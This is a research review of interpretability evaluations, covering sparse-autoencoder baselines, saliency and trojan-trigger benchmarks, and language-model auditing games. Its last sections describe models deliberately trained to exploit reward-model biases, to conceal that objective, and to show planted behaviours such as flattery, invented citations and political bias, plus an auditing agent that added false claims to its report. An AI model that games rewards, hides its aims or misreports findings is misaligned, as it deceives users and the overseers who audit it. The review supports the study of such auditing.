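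A rough calculation shows why good reconstruction is weak evidence that an SAE has found the true features. Given any vector in 100 dimensions and 3,200 unrelated random directions, the best-aligned direction will typically have a cosine similarity of about a third with the vector, so subtracting the right amount of it removes about a ninth of the squared length. Repeating this 20 times on what remains leaves around (8/9)²⁰, or a tenth, of the original squared length. This procedure could therefore explain about 90% of the variance with random directions. An SAE has to choose its features in a single step, which is harder, but it still has many ways to rebuild an activation without finding the true features.

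The artificial data may be harder than real data because its features are more crowded. About 20 features are active at once in 100 dimensions, whereas the main SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained on Gemma used 160 in 2,304 dimensions. The artificial features were also independent, whereas a language model's real features are correlated. Korznikov and colleagues also tested the four designs on SynthSAEBench, an artificial benchmark with correlated features. TopK again did best, with an average similarity of up to 0.83 between true features and their nearest SAE directions. The others reached only 0.31 to 0.50 while explaining 77–89% of the variance.

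### SAEs with frozen random parts

Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted versions on real activations. The Frozen Decoder gives every feature a fixed random direction d, but its encoder still learns when to use each one. The Frozen Encoder has fixed random rows in W, so chance largely determines which texts a feature responds to, while training adjusts the thresholds and the directions d. The Soft-Frozen Decoder starts with random directions and lets them move, as long as each keeps a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. This version was based on the observation that an ordinary SAE explained 80% of the variance after only 5% of the training steps, compared with 86% at the end, even though most of its directions had barely moved by then.

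The SAEs had 73,728 features and were trained on 500 million tokens of text. They were scored on explained variance, interpretability, sparse probing and causal editing. To measure interpretability, GPT-4o-mini wrote a label for each of 200 random features after reading texts that activated it. A separate copy of the model then used the label to guess which of 100 new texts would activate the feature. Half of the texts did, so random guessing scores 0.5. Sparse probing finds the single feature that best tracks a concept, such as a profession or the sentiment of a review, and tests a classifier that uses only that feature. Causal editing tests whether swapping feature values changes one fact in the model's output, such as which country Paris is in, without changing others, such as the language people speak there.

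In the headline comparison, the random baselines scored 0.87 against 0.90 for the trained SAE on interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. These figures come from different baselines. The 0.69 belongs to the Frozen Decoder and the 0.73 to the Soft-Frozen Decoder, and no single baseline did as well as the trained SAE on everything. These are the results for BatchTopK in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B:

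| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

Classifiers using five features from the trained SAE were wrong 15% of the time, compared with 20% for the Frozen Decoder and 28% for the Soft-Frozen Decoder. Korznikov and colleagues also ran significance tests across two models and three layers. The trained SAE was significantly better on explained variance in all 30 comparisons, on one-feature probing in 21 of 30, and on causal editing in 20 of 30. Their claim that the baselines "match" trained SAEs is too strong, although the gaps are embarrassingly small given that the baselines are partly random.

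The Soft-Frozen Decoder is also much less random than its name suggests. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance that an arbitrary direction lies within reach of any of the 73,728 starting points is below 10⁻³¹⁵. That rules out representing a given concept exactly, but a feature can still point partly toward it. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can have a similarity of up to √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that starting point. Two random directions in this space rarely exceed 0.06, so 0.6 is a strong match. Even at the tightest limit in the paper, 0.95, a feature can reach 0.31. The good editing scores therefore show that an SAE can work with rather inaccurate directions, but not that it can work with random ones.

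For interpretability, the Frozen Decoder isn't a proper random baseline either. A feature's label describes the texts that activate it, and this version's encoder can still learn which texts those are. The Frozen Encoder is a fairer baseline, and it did much worse. Only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7, while the average for the trained SAE was 0.90.

The editing test's score averages success at changing the target fact and success at leaving the others alone, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. In layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, the trained SAEs scored about 0.53 and the frozen versions 0.48 to 0.52. Because the trained SAEs were barely better than doing nothing, their tie with the frozen baselines on this test is weak evidence about whether their features are real.

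Sparse probing seems to give the clearest example of a misleading score, because it picks the best of tens of thousands of features. Random directions can reach an accuracy of 0.69, which would look respectable without that comparison.

Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the metrics, not a verdict on SAEs. That reading is reasonable, but it still weakens the case for SAEs, because scores like these were a large part of the evidence that SAEs had found real features. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training the three baselines alongside any new SAE design and looking at the gap on each metric separately.

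### SAEs trained on random language models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the language model rather than the SAE, much as the 2018 saliency test did with image classifiers. They used the Pythia family of open models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one version, they replaced all the weights with random numbers with the same mean and variance. In another, they kept the learned embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input, and randomised most of the other weights. They also used the models as they were before training. As a control, they fed the trained model a new random vector each time a token occurred, even if the same token had appeared before.

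For each SAE, a language model labelled 100 randomly chosen features and then judged whether the tokens marked in new texts were the ones that activated the feature. In the largest Pythia model, the ROC curves for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. The randomised versions did relatively badly in small models such as the 70-million-parameter one. This fits Anthropic's 2023 finding that similar scores separated trained one-layer models from random ones.

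The features suggest an explanation. A random network still receives the same vector for "papers" every time, and its layers don't entirely scramble it, so an SAE can learn a feature for that word. The label "the word 'papers'" then predicts the feature's activity very well. Some labels were less sensible. One feature from a random model responded to "Stark" in Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark, but its label described people or entities with authority over something.

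Heap and colleagues then measured how widely each feature's activity was spread across tokens. In trained models, features covered more tokens in later layers, and some that covered many tokens still had accurate labels. Features from the random models mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens. The average interpretability score did not reflect this difference. The result also depends on the data. Heap and colleagues point out that earlier work on chess found that SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. Useful chess concepts such as a knight fork do not correspond to single tokens, so a random network's single-token features would not capture them.

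### Harmful requests and difficult datasets

Beating a random baseline would show that an SAE has learned something, but not that it is useful. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test of whether SAEs help detect harmful user requests, a task that matters to developers. They expected SAEs to have an advantage on unfamiliar requests, because a classifier limited to a few meaningful features should be less likely to fit accidental quirks of its training data than an ordinary linear probe, which uses the whole activation.

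The team trained its classifiers on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from different datasets. Some of the harmful prompts included jailbreaks, text designed to get around a model's refusals, and the test used jailbreaks that did not appear in training. Some harmless prompts looked harmful, such as those asking the model to repeat a nasty request in capital letters.

The linear probe was nearly perfect even on the unfamiliar prompts. No single SAE feature could fit even the training data. A classifier using about 20 features could, and it did well on new prompts of the same kind but distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. More training on chat data closed only about half the gap between SAEs and the linear probe. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstructions of the activations did worse than one trained on the originals, which suggests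 that the SAE had lost relevant information.

SAEs did help the researchers find a quirk in the training data. While inspecting the best features, they noticed one for question marks and realised that only the harmless training prompts contained questions. They fixed this and other quirks before comparing the methods. The fixes presumably improved the linear probe too, so the final scores understate what the SAE contributed to the project.

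Smith and colleagues also describe how someone could game the average interpretability score. Most of an SAE's features could each respond to one particular pair of tokens, while a few features that are always active and impossible to label do all the reconstruction. The average score would still be very high, so they recommend weighting each feature's score by how often it is active.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested probing more broadly, on many datasets and under four kinds of difficulty: few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data unlike the training data. On average, logistic regression beat the SAE probes in all four. SAE probes did better on some datasets, which would matter if one could tell in advance when to use them. The researchers therefore compared ensembles that included SAE probes with ensembles of ordinary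 methods only, and found no way of adding SAEs that consistently improved results. This is a good design because it counts occasional usefulness without letting a tool's makers choose the occasions afterwards.

The same group had been more hopeful in an earlier post. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes the new results as "substantially more negative" and warns that reconstruction error may be a poor predictor of performance on useful tasks.

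### Steering against a prompt

Probing tests whether a feature can detect a concept. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) also tests whether a feature can steer a model, using two layers in each of two Gemma models and 500 concepts per layer. The concepts came from the labels of existing SAE features. Each concept had 144 training examples, made up of responses containing the concept, written by GPT-4o-mini, and ordinary responses from the Gemma model for contrast. The detection test also included responses that used a related word in a different sense, which ought to expose a feature like the one for "coff".

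To test steering, the researchers gave the model ordinary instructions while pushing it towards a concept. Another language model rated each response from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean:

3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a zero on any of the three gives zero. This prevents a method from scoring well by mentioning bridges in answer to every question.

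Asking the model to include the concept worked best for steering, followed by finetuning. SAEs were not competitive at steering or detection, and did worse on both than difference-in-means, which takes the average activation on texts with the concept and subtracts the average on texts without it. Prompting is arguably an unfair comparison, since developers train these models to follow instructions. Difference-in-means has no such advantage, though it needs labelled examples, whereas an SAE learns its features without them.

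Poor labels could also explain part of the result. If a feature labelled "coffee" actually stands for "coff", the SAE loses points on AxBench when the feature fails to produce text about coffee. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tested this by matching features to the topic tags that users had put on their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They removed features that seemed unlikely to affect the output, kept the 50 best matches, and tuned the steering strength for each feature separately. With these changes, SAEs came close to LoRA, a common finetuning method that trains a small set of added weights, but still did worse than prompting.

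This is good evidence that some SAE features steer well and had been missed because of bad labels. It is less convincing as evidence for SAEs as a whole. The LoRA score came from AxBench, so the two methods were not tested on the same concepts, and the selection favoured concepts for which the SAE had a good feature. The method also needs a large labelled dataset, which removes much of the advantage of learning features without labels, because someone who already has texts tagged "baseball" can compute a difference in means.

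### Were these the right tests?

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected that probing with a few features does not really test SAEs. Even if an SAE split activations perfectly into concepts that people understand, a classifier limited to a few of them might handle unfamiliar data no better than an ordinary probe. On this view, DeepMind had instead tested whether classifiers should use few concepts. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that a slightly worse score would have been acceptable, but that such a large gap meant the SAE had failed to find the right concept, either because the model has no single concept of harmful intent or because the SAE was bad.

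The reply leaves open the possibility, raised by another commenter on the post, that the model's concept of harmful intent differs slightly from the benchmark's definition. An SAE that found the model's concept would then score lower than a probe trained on the benchmark's definition, even though the SAE would represent the model's concept more accurately. The commenter suggested predicting something the model does, such as whether it will refuse a request. That would be a fairer test of an interpretability tool, and it is closer to diagnosis.

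Marks would prefer tests in which a person reads the features and decides which ones a classifier may use. In earlier work, Marks and colleagues removed a classifier's reliance on gender by deleting the features that looked gender-related, without needing data that separated gender from profession. Someone later found that deleting gendered words from the text also worked well. Marks accepted that this made the SAE result less impressive, but still thought the method might help on harder problems where no such shortcut exists.

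Both sides agree that SAEs may be useful for exploration, because an SAE can suggest an explanation that nobody thought to test. A linear probe finds only what its training labels specify, while a list of active features can reveal something unexpected, as with the question marks. During exploration, a badly labeled feature wastes some time but does little harm if the researcher checks it. However, there is little evidence that SAEs have a special advantage here. Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws in datasets with simpler methods, such as reading the texts that an ordinary probe scored highest. The DeepMind team thought these methods would probably have caught its own problem too. Audits in which someone knows the answer beforehand can test whether SAEs help people find hidden flaws in language models.

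### Neurons as a baseline

SAEs were originally built because neurons were supposedly unreadable. None of these comparisons addresses that premise, which two groups disputed in late 2026. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that most neurons make sense on their own. Cammarata estimated that about 90% of the neurons in one open language model have a single main job, if a neuron's positive and negative activations are treated as separate. Anthropic researchers reported in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026) that a neuron seldom contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

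Cammarata's estimate is a stronger claim than Anthropic's finding. A neuron that helps with French in some texts and with tax law in others would count against the estimate because it has two functions, but it would be consistent with the finding because it never performs both at once. Neither claim implies that neurons are as consistently about one thing as SAE features are. Jørgensen and Hansen cite a 2025 comparison by Fereidouni and colleagues in which SAE features were more consistent than neurons.

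If most neurons are readable, though, random directions are too weak a baseline for SAEs. Neurons need no extra training and lose no information through imperfect reconstruction, so an SAE should have to outperform them on the same task, with the same labelling method. A fair comparison would train the SAE on the neurons' own activations. Many of the SAEs in the tests above were instead trained on the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads and adds to, whose individual numbers are not neurons. The comparison would also have to account for dictionary size, since picking the best of 73,728 features gives an SAE more chances than picking the best of a few thousand neurons.

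Neurons need a random baseline too. A neuron that responds to one word is as easy to label as the "papers" feature from an untrained model, so its label is not evidence of a learned concept. Applying the same labelling method to the neurons of a model with random weights would show how much of the 90% is due to training.

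## Planted bugs in image classifiers

Researchers can test whether interpretability tools help diagnose defects by training a known defect into an image classifier, giving a tool's output to people or to a scoring rule, and counting how often they identify the defect correctly. Several groups ran tests like this between 2020 and 2024. The tools tended to do best when users already had a good idea of what the bug was and so needed a tool least.

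### Four bugs and fifteen methods

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, created four bugs and sorted them according to whether they enter through the training data, the model's weights, or the images the model receives after training. To create a spurious correlation, they pasted every bird in the training set onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The resulting network was 97% accurate on pictures of sky and bamboo with no animal in them, so it had learned the backgrounds. To create mislabelled examples, they flipped 10% of the training labels. They also re-initialised a network's weights, as in the 2018 randomisation test, and gave networks images unlike any in their training data.

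They then scored maps from 15 saliency methods. For the spurious correlation, the ideal map would mark the whole background and none of the animal. Thirteen methods had a structural similarity (SSIM) of 0.44 to 0.70 with this ideal, but SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which had done well in the ROAR test, scored below 0.08. They also used a more lenient target, which weighted the background by a saliency map of the scene without the animal. All 15 methods scored at least 0.78 against this target, and VarGrad scored highest, at 0.98. The researchers concluded that the methods can identify this bug. That is a little generous, because agreement with a target made from a saliency map shows that the maps are consistent, and consistent maps can still be wrong. The only baseline was random noise, which scored almost zero. An edge detector would have been harder to beat, because backgrounds such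 as a bamboo forest contain many edges.

The test for mislabelled examples compared two saliency maps of the same training image, one from a network that had learned the correct label and one from a network that had learned the wrong label. Their similarity was 0.73 to 0.99, depending on the method, so the maps gave little sign of the error. The methods may not be at fault, because a network that has learned to label a particular dog a bird may still be using the part of the image that shows the dog, and a saliency map can only show which parts of an image a network uses.

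Judging maps by eye can be misleading when a network is given unfamiliar images. When the researchers gave pictures of clothing to a network trained on ImageNet photographs, its gradient maps had a structural similarity (SSIM) of 0.57 with those of a network trained on clothing, but the two networks' rankings of the pixels were uncorrelated.

### Deciding whether to sell a classifier

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people, most of whom had some machine learning experience, to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. Each participant saw photographs, the predicted breeds, and maps from one of three methods: the gradient, integrated gradients, or SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend the classifier for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

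The participants firmly rejected classifiers with a re-initialised top layer, with bad training labels, or with unfamiliar breeds to classify, mainly because they could see that the predicted breeds were wrong. These three conditions therefore provide little evidence about the maps. The bad-labels condition was also much cruder than the 10% version, because the researchers randomised all the training labels.

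The classifier with the spurious correlation was a better test because its predictions did not reveal the fault, since each breed had its own background, such as a highway for pugs, in both the training and test images. With gradient maps, the average rating was 3.9 for the normal classifier and 2.4 for the faulty one, and with SmoothGrad it was 3.8 and 2.0. With integrated gradients, people rated the faulty classifier slightly higher, at 3.1 against 2.8. Even the two good results are hard to interpret, because every reported rating came from someone who had maps. Some participants might have become suspicious without them, just from seeing every pug on a highway.

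### Cues that nobody suspects

In the 2020 scoring tests, the researchers knew which cue to look for. A follow-up, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022), considered an engineer who receives a network for diagnosing arthritis from X-rays and does not know that it relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of the image. The researchers trained networks to estimate bone age from X-rays of hands, grade arthritis in knees, and recognise dog breeds. In each case they tied one class to a tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. To check that a network had learned the cue, they measured

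score = P(f(x + cue) = j, given that f(x) ≠ j)

where f(x) is the network's prediction for image x and j is the class tied to the cue. They counted a network as faulty if adding the cue switched more than 85% of predictions to that class, and as normal if no cue switched more than 10%.

This score can be computed from the model's inputs and outputs alone. Anyone who suspects that the model relies on the tag can paste it onto some X-rays and check whether the predictions change, which is a more direct test than a saliency map. An interpretability tool is most valuable when it leads someone to suspect the tag in the first place, so the most important tests are those in which the user doesn't already know about the cue.

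Even with known cues, the results were mixed. On the bone-age task, maps of images with the tag had a similarity of 0.65 to 0.81 with an ideal map that marked only the tag. For the blurred background, the similarity was only 0.13 to 0.21. The maps also marked the tag for normal networks that did not rely on it. On the dog task, gradient maps had a similarity of 0.71 with the ideal for the faulty networks and 0.76 for the normal ones, so a bright tag in a gradient map was not evidence that the network used the tag.

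The engineer in the example might also look only at X-rays without the tag. To simulate this, the researchers compared the faulty and normal networks' maps of ordinary images. On the bone-age task, the similarity was 0.75 for guided backpropagation and 0.35 to 0.39 for the other three methods. The researchers interpret these scores as evidence that the maps fail to warn the user, although by their own rule of thumb, scores of 0.2 to 0.4 mean only weak similarity. The maps did differ, but maps from two normal networks might differ as much, and nothing in the faulty network's maps indicated a tag.

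The human study had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. The researchers told one group about possible spurious cues and did not tell the other. Participants saw only the predictions or also had one of three tools. One was SmoothGrad. Another was TCAV, which measures how sensitive a class score is to a concept that the user defines with example images. The third used influence functions, which rank the training images by their effect on a prediction. These are the median ratings, on the same scale from 1 to 5:

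| Tool | Normal, not told | Faulty, not told | Normal, told | Faulty, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Among people who had not been warned about the cues, no tool brought the faulty classifier's median rating below 3. SmoothGrad and TCAV lowered it by a point compared with predictions only, but a rating of 3 is neutral and probably would not stop a release. Only people who had TCAV and had been warned about the cues rejected the faulty classifier. This makes sense, because TCAV can test for a hospital tag only if someone thinks of hospital tags and collects pictures of them.

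Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, objected to the similarity measures. They built one artificial heatmap that always marked the right thing and another that was pure noise. The measure for unknown cues barely distinguished them, giving the perfect heatmap 0.991 and the noise 0.996. (Noise had scored near zero in the 2020 tests, so SSIM probably depends a lot on how the maps are scaled.) Cardozo and colleagues instead trained a classifier to predict from an explanation whether the network being explained was faulty, and tested it on networks it had not seen. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. On a dataset of simple 3D shapes, the classifier was right 99% to 100% of the time using integrated-gradients maps, even for images that did not contain the cue and belonged to other classes, where a person could see nothing wrong.

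This shows that the maps contained information about the fault, but it does not make them useful to the engineer with the X-rays. The classifier had learned from 70 faulty and 70 clean networks, all labeled, and someone who can produce 70 networks with a particular fault already knows what the fault is.

### Faults that leave accuracy intact

Denain and Steinhardt (2022), in *Auditing Visualizations*, dealt with the problem that normal networks also differ from one another. They trained 12 normal ImageNet classifiers that differed only in their random seed, and collected or trained 24 abnormal ones. For a given image, they scored the suspect network's picture z against the normal networks' pictures z₁ to z₁₂:

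A = (average of d(z, zᵢ)) / (average of d(zᵢ, zⱼ))

The distance d is designed to match human judgements of similarity. A score of about 1 means the suspect differs from the normal networks as much as they differ from one another. A method counted as detecting a fault if the suspect's average score over 50 ordinary images was higher than that of all 12 normal networks. A thirteenth normal network would score highest by chance about 1 time in 13.

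Ten of the abnormal networks had stark differences, mostly from training on noisy, stylised or adversarially altered images. The other 14 had subtler faults. Six contained trojans, which are planted associations between a trigger pattern and a wrong answer. Four were trained on images with the number of the correct class printed in the corner, one was trained on photographs with blurred faces, and three were trained without any pictures of one class, such as backpacks. The methods were four kinds of saliency map, as well as caricatures, which are synthetic images that activate a layer of the network in the same way as the original photograph. The table shows how many networks each method detected.

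| Method | Stark (of 10) | Trojan (of 6) | Printed number (of 4) | Blurred faces (of 1) | Missing class (of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 9 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 10 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM | 9 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 9 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Caricatures | 10 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the stark cases had noticeably lower accuracy on ordinary test images, so an engineer would have found them without looking at any pictures. Anyone can also find a missing class by checking accuracy one class at a time, because a network that was never trained on backpacks misclassifies every backpack.

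Denain and Steinhardt also tested whether the anomaly score was higher on images that set off the fault, using 40 such images and 40 normal ones. In 54% of the results, the AUROC was between 0.4 and 0.6, which was indistinguishable from guessing. For missing classes, only 2 of 33 results exceeded 0.7. Trojans were the main exception, with all four saliency methods picking out the images containing the trigger with an AUROC of at least 0.94.

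Integrated gradients succeeded here even though it had detected only one of the six trojaned networks. The detection test used ordinary images without the trigger, and the method's maps of those images looked normal. The maps changed once someone supplied the trigger. Caricatures, by contrast, detected all six networks but for most layers were poor at identifying the triggered images. A single score for "finding trojans" would have hidden that each method did well on one task and poorly on the other.

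The researchers deliberately made these tests easy. Real networks differ in far more than their random seed, and half of the trojans were not very stealthy, having altered 30% to 50% of the training data. The researchers therefore give a failure much more weight than a pass. Removing one class out of 1,000 may barely change what a network computes for other images, in which case the pictures should look the same. This could excuse some failures, but not for pictures of the missing class, where the network's predictions must differ.

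### Reconstructing a trojan's trigger

All these methods need someone to supply images, and an engineer is unlikely to have pictures of an unknown trigger. In 2023, Stephen Casper, Li and colleagues built a benchmark around this problem by planting 12 trojans in an ImageNet classifier (*Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*). Four were triggered by a small patch. For example, a smiley emoji anywhere in a picture made the classifier label it "bullfrog". Another four were triggered by a visual style, such as the texture of jellybeans, and the last four by a natural object, such as a fork, which produced the label "cicada". To plant each patch or style trojan, the researchers altered about 1 in 3,000 training images. The patches worked 92% to 98% of the time, the styles 82% to 100%, and the natural objects 31% to 43%. Accuracy on clean images fell by 2.9 percentage points.

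The first test gave 16 saliency methods an unrealistic advantage by using images that already contained a patch. Each method was scored on the correlation between the bright area of its map and the patch, over 100 images. Only occlusion, which covers one region of the image at a time and records how the prediction changes, consistently beat an edge detector.

The near-perfect AUROCs in *Auditing Visualizations* are compatible with this result because the two tests had different criteria for success. Denain and Steinhardt compared maps of the same image from different networks, so a map only had to change in some way when the trojan was active. Casper and colleagues required the map to highlight the patch. An engineer who has one network and no clean version to compare it with needs the map to do this too.

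Feature synthesis methods do not need images of the trigger. They start from a class, such as cicada, and construct pictures that push the network towards it, in the hope that these will resemble the trigger. Casper and colleagues tested nine of them on 1,000 people. Each person saw pictures from one method, or from all nine together, and tried to pick the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Averaging the published results by type of trigger gives the following percentages of correct answers for seven of the methods and for the combination:

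| Method | Patch | Style | Natural object | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust feature-level adversaries | 51 | 12 | 80 | 47 |
| Same, with a retrained image generator | 42 | 13 | 71 | 42 |
| SNAFUE | 29 | 10 | 77 | 39 |
| Feature visualisation of the output (CPPN) | 62 | 6 | 45 | 37 |
| Adversarial patches | 48 | 18 | 25 | 30 |
| TABOR | 20 | 27 | 9 | 18 |
| Feature visualisation of the output (Fourier) | 12 | 13 | 11 | 12 |
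| All nine methods together | 58 | 8 | 81 | 49 |

Robust feature-level adversaries are patches made to fool the network by adjusting the internal activations of an image generator. SNAFUE searches a large collection of real image fragments for ones that the network represents similarly to these patches. Casper helped invent all three top methods, so the choice of benchmark might have favoured them. But the people answering the questions had no such stake, and the gap between 80% and 12.5% for natural objects is too large for that bias to explain. For styles, even the best methods did no better overall than guessing.

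Averages also hide how misleading a picture can be. The fork trigger was obvious to 98% of people with the first method but to only 1% with the second, which is closely related. For the jellybean style, none of the 100 people using SNAFUE chose the right answer. The chance of this happening with random guesses is about 2 in a million, so the pictures must have led people to wrong answers, and they would have done better without a tool.

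The researchers also tried replacing the people with CLIP, a model that matches images to text. CLIP's average confidence in the right answer was only 6% for the method that worked best for people. It was highest, at 21%, for the Fourier feature visualisation in the bottom row of single methods, with which people had done no better than chance. An automatic judge is much cheaper than human participants, but a developer who tuned a tool to raise CLIP's confidence would probably have made it worse for people.

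### The public competition

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports other teams' results on the benchmark. One challenge was to beat the 49% record on the 12 original trojans, and a team led by Jieun Yun did so with a modified version of the retrained image generator. The triggers were already public, so the team could compare its pictures with the right answers while developing the method.

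The other challenge was a stricter test. The network contained four more natural-object trojans whose triggers the organisers had kept secret. Entrants could use any method to find the triggers but had no list of options to choose from, so lucky guesses were unlikely. The triggers were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Of the five entries, Yun's and Angus Nicolson's identified all four, two others identified three, and one that used SNAFUE found only the spoon.

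Both perfect entries compared the trojaned network with a clean one. Nicolson's method, TextCAVs, takes a long list of words, estimates how sensitive each network's prediction of a given class is to each word, and looks for words to which the trojaned network is much more sensitive. Such a comparison works well if a clean version exists. A company that has just fine-tuned a model usually still has the earlier version, but if the fault was there from the start, the company has no clean copy to compare with.

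Style triggers remained unsolved. The organisers suggest that either current methods cannot reveal them or the pictures are too hard for untrained people to interpret. Testing experts on the same pictures would help distinguish between these explanations.

### From ratings to named causes

The answers required in these studies became more demanding over time. In 2020 participants rated a classifier. Someone who rated every classifier low would have appeared to catch every bug, so the ratings were informative only because a normal classifier was included. In the 2023 benchmark, people chose the cause from eight options. With an 80% success rate on natural objects and a 12.5% chance of guessing correctly, a correct answer has a likelihood ratio of 6.4. If people had to name the trigger unprompted and guessed it 1 time in 100, a 40% success rate would give a ratio of 40. The secret trojans came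 closest to this test, but four triggers and five teams are a small sample.

The later studies kept the planted bug and the comparison with something trivial, such as chance or an edge detector. They mostly dropped a valuable part of the 2022 study, the group of people who saw only the model's predictions. Without such a group, the competition can't show how much of a team's success came from its tool and how much from guessing what the organisers would hide.

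Each synthesis method in the trojan tests also started from the affected class, which an engineer who suspects a network has a trojan would not know. Running such a method on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, with ten pictures for each, would produce 10,000 pictures, nearly all showing things the network should associate with the class. One team in the competition found that these ordinary features tended to crowd out the trojan even when the team was working on the affected class.

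Casper and colleagues named language models as a next step. The same design can be used there, with a planted behaviour in place of a trigger, but the comparison group is much stronger because an investigator without an interpretability tool can still talk to the model.

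## Planted behaviours in language models

In an auditing game, one group of researchers plants a flaw in a model, and investigators try to find it without knowing what it is. The game is closer to a developer's real problem than the competition with secret trojans was, because nobody tells the investigators which of the model's outputs the flaw affects.

### The hidden objective

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known auditing game, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They planted an objective rather than a single bad habit. Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a second network that imitates human raters and scores the chatbot's answers. If the reward model has a bias, such as overrating long answers, the chatbot can learn to exploit it. Marks and colleagues trained a model to do whatever it predicted reward models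 would score highly, whether or not users would like it.

Marks and colleagues first trained the model on invented documents about research into reward-model biases. In the documents, researchers at Oxford study more than 500 reward models and find that they favour certain behaviours that users dislike. People then joke online about AI recipes with chocolate in the wrong dishes. In the documents, reward models also give very low scores to answers that attribute a model's odd behaviour to training errors, so a model that aims for high scores has a reason not to disclose the cause. Marks and colleagues then trained the model to exploit some of the biases. It also began to exploit others that appeared only in the documents, which is good evidence that it had learned the general objective and not just specific behaviours.

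To win the game, a team had to find the objective behind symptoms such as chocolate in a risotto recipe, not just notice the symptoms.

Three of the four teams could examine the model's internals and search its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only send the model messages, and it failed. The successful teams' methods included sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to elicit the objective, and analysis of the training data. Every team that had the model's internals also had the data, so the game can't show how much the interpretability tools contributed.

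The two kinds of access probably helped in different ways. SAE features can suggest a topic to investigate, such as reward models, but someone still has to work out how the topic relates to the model's behaviour. A training document about the Oxford study explains the biases in plain English, so a team that finds a few of these documents has most of the answer. SAEs would matter most to a team with access to the model's internals but not its training data, and no team had that combination. Searching the data may also have been more useful here than in a real audit, because natural flaws rarely come with documents that describe them.

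### Replacing the teams with agents

Auditing games with human players are hard to repeat because there are few expert auditors, and those who know the answer can't play again. Anthropic's *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (July 2025) describes language-model agents that can play the same game many times from the same starting point. Researchers can give a tool to some agents and not others, and compare how often each group succeeds.

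An agent with chat, interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data solved the hidden-objective game 13% of the time. It tended to fixate on its first idea. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Both the interpretability tools and the data search were key to winning. In one run, the agent used interpretability to hypothesise that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed it by talking to the model. The tool provided a lead here, although it was to another symptom.

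Anthropic had also used this game while developing the agents, so the success rates may be too high. The agents made mistakes that people would not, such as losing track of a long investigation, so a tool that helps them may not help a human auditor.

An agent can also report many false answers alongside the correct one. In one run that Anthropic published as a success, the agent's report traced the problem to the fictional Oxford study and more than 630 related references. It then falsely claimed that the training data contained systematic fabrications in virtually every field of knowledge. A developer who believed the whole report would have wasted a lot of time.

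### Fifty-six models and thirteen sets of tools

A tool might do well on one planted flaw for reasons that do not apply to others. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore planted 14 behaviours in versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Some of these behaviours, such as flattery and self-promotion, appear in many ordinary conversations. Others appear only in particular contexts. For example, one model invents citations when asked for sources on AI safety, and another favours Russia's interests in policy discussions.

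The researchers planted each of 14 behaviours in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 documents about fictional researchers discovering the behaviour in the model. They also trained the models not to disclose their behaviours, using either a weaker or a stronger method, which gave 56 models in total (14 × 2 × 2). Models that received the stronger training were generally harder to audit.

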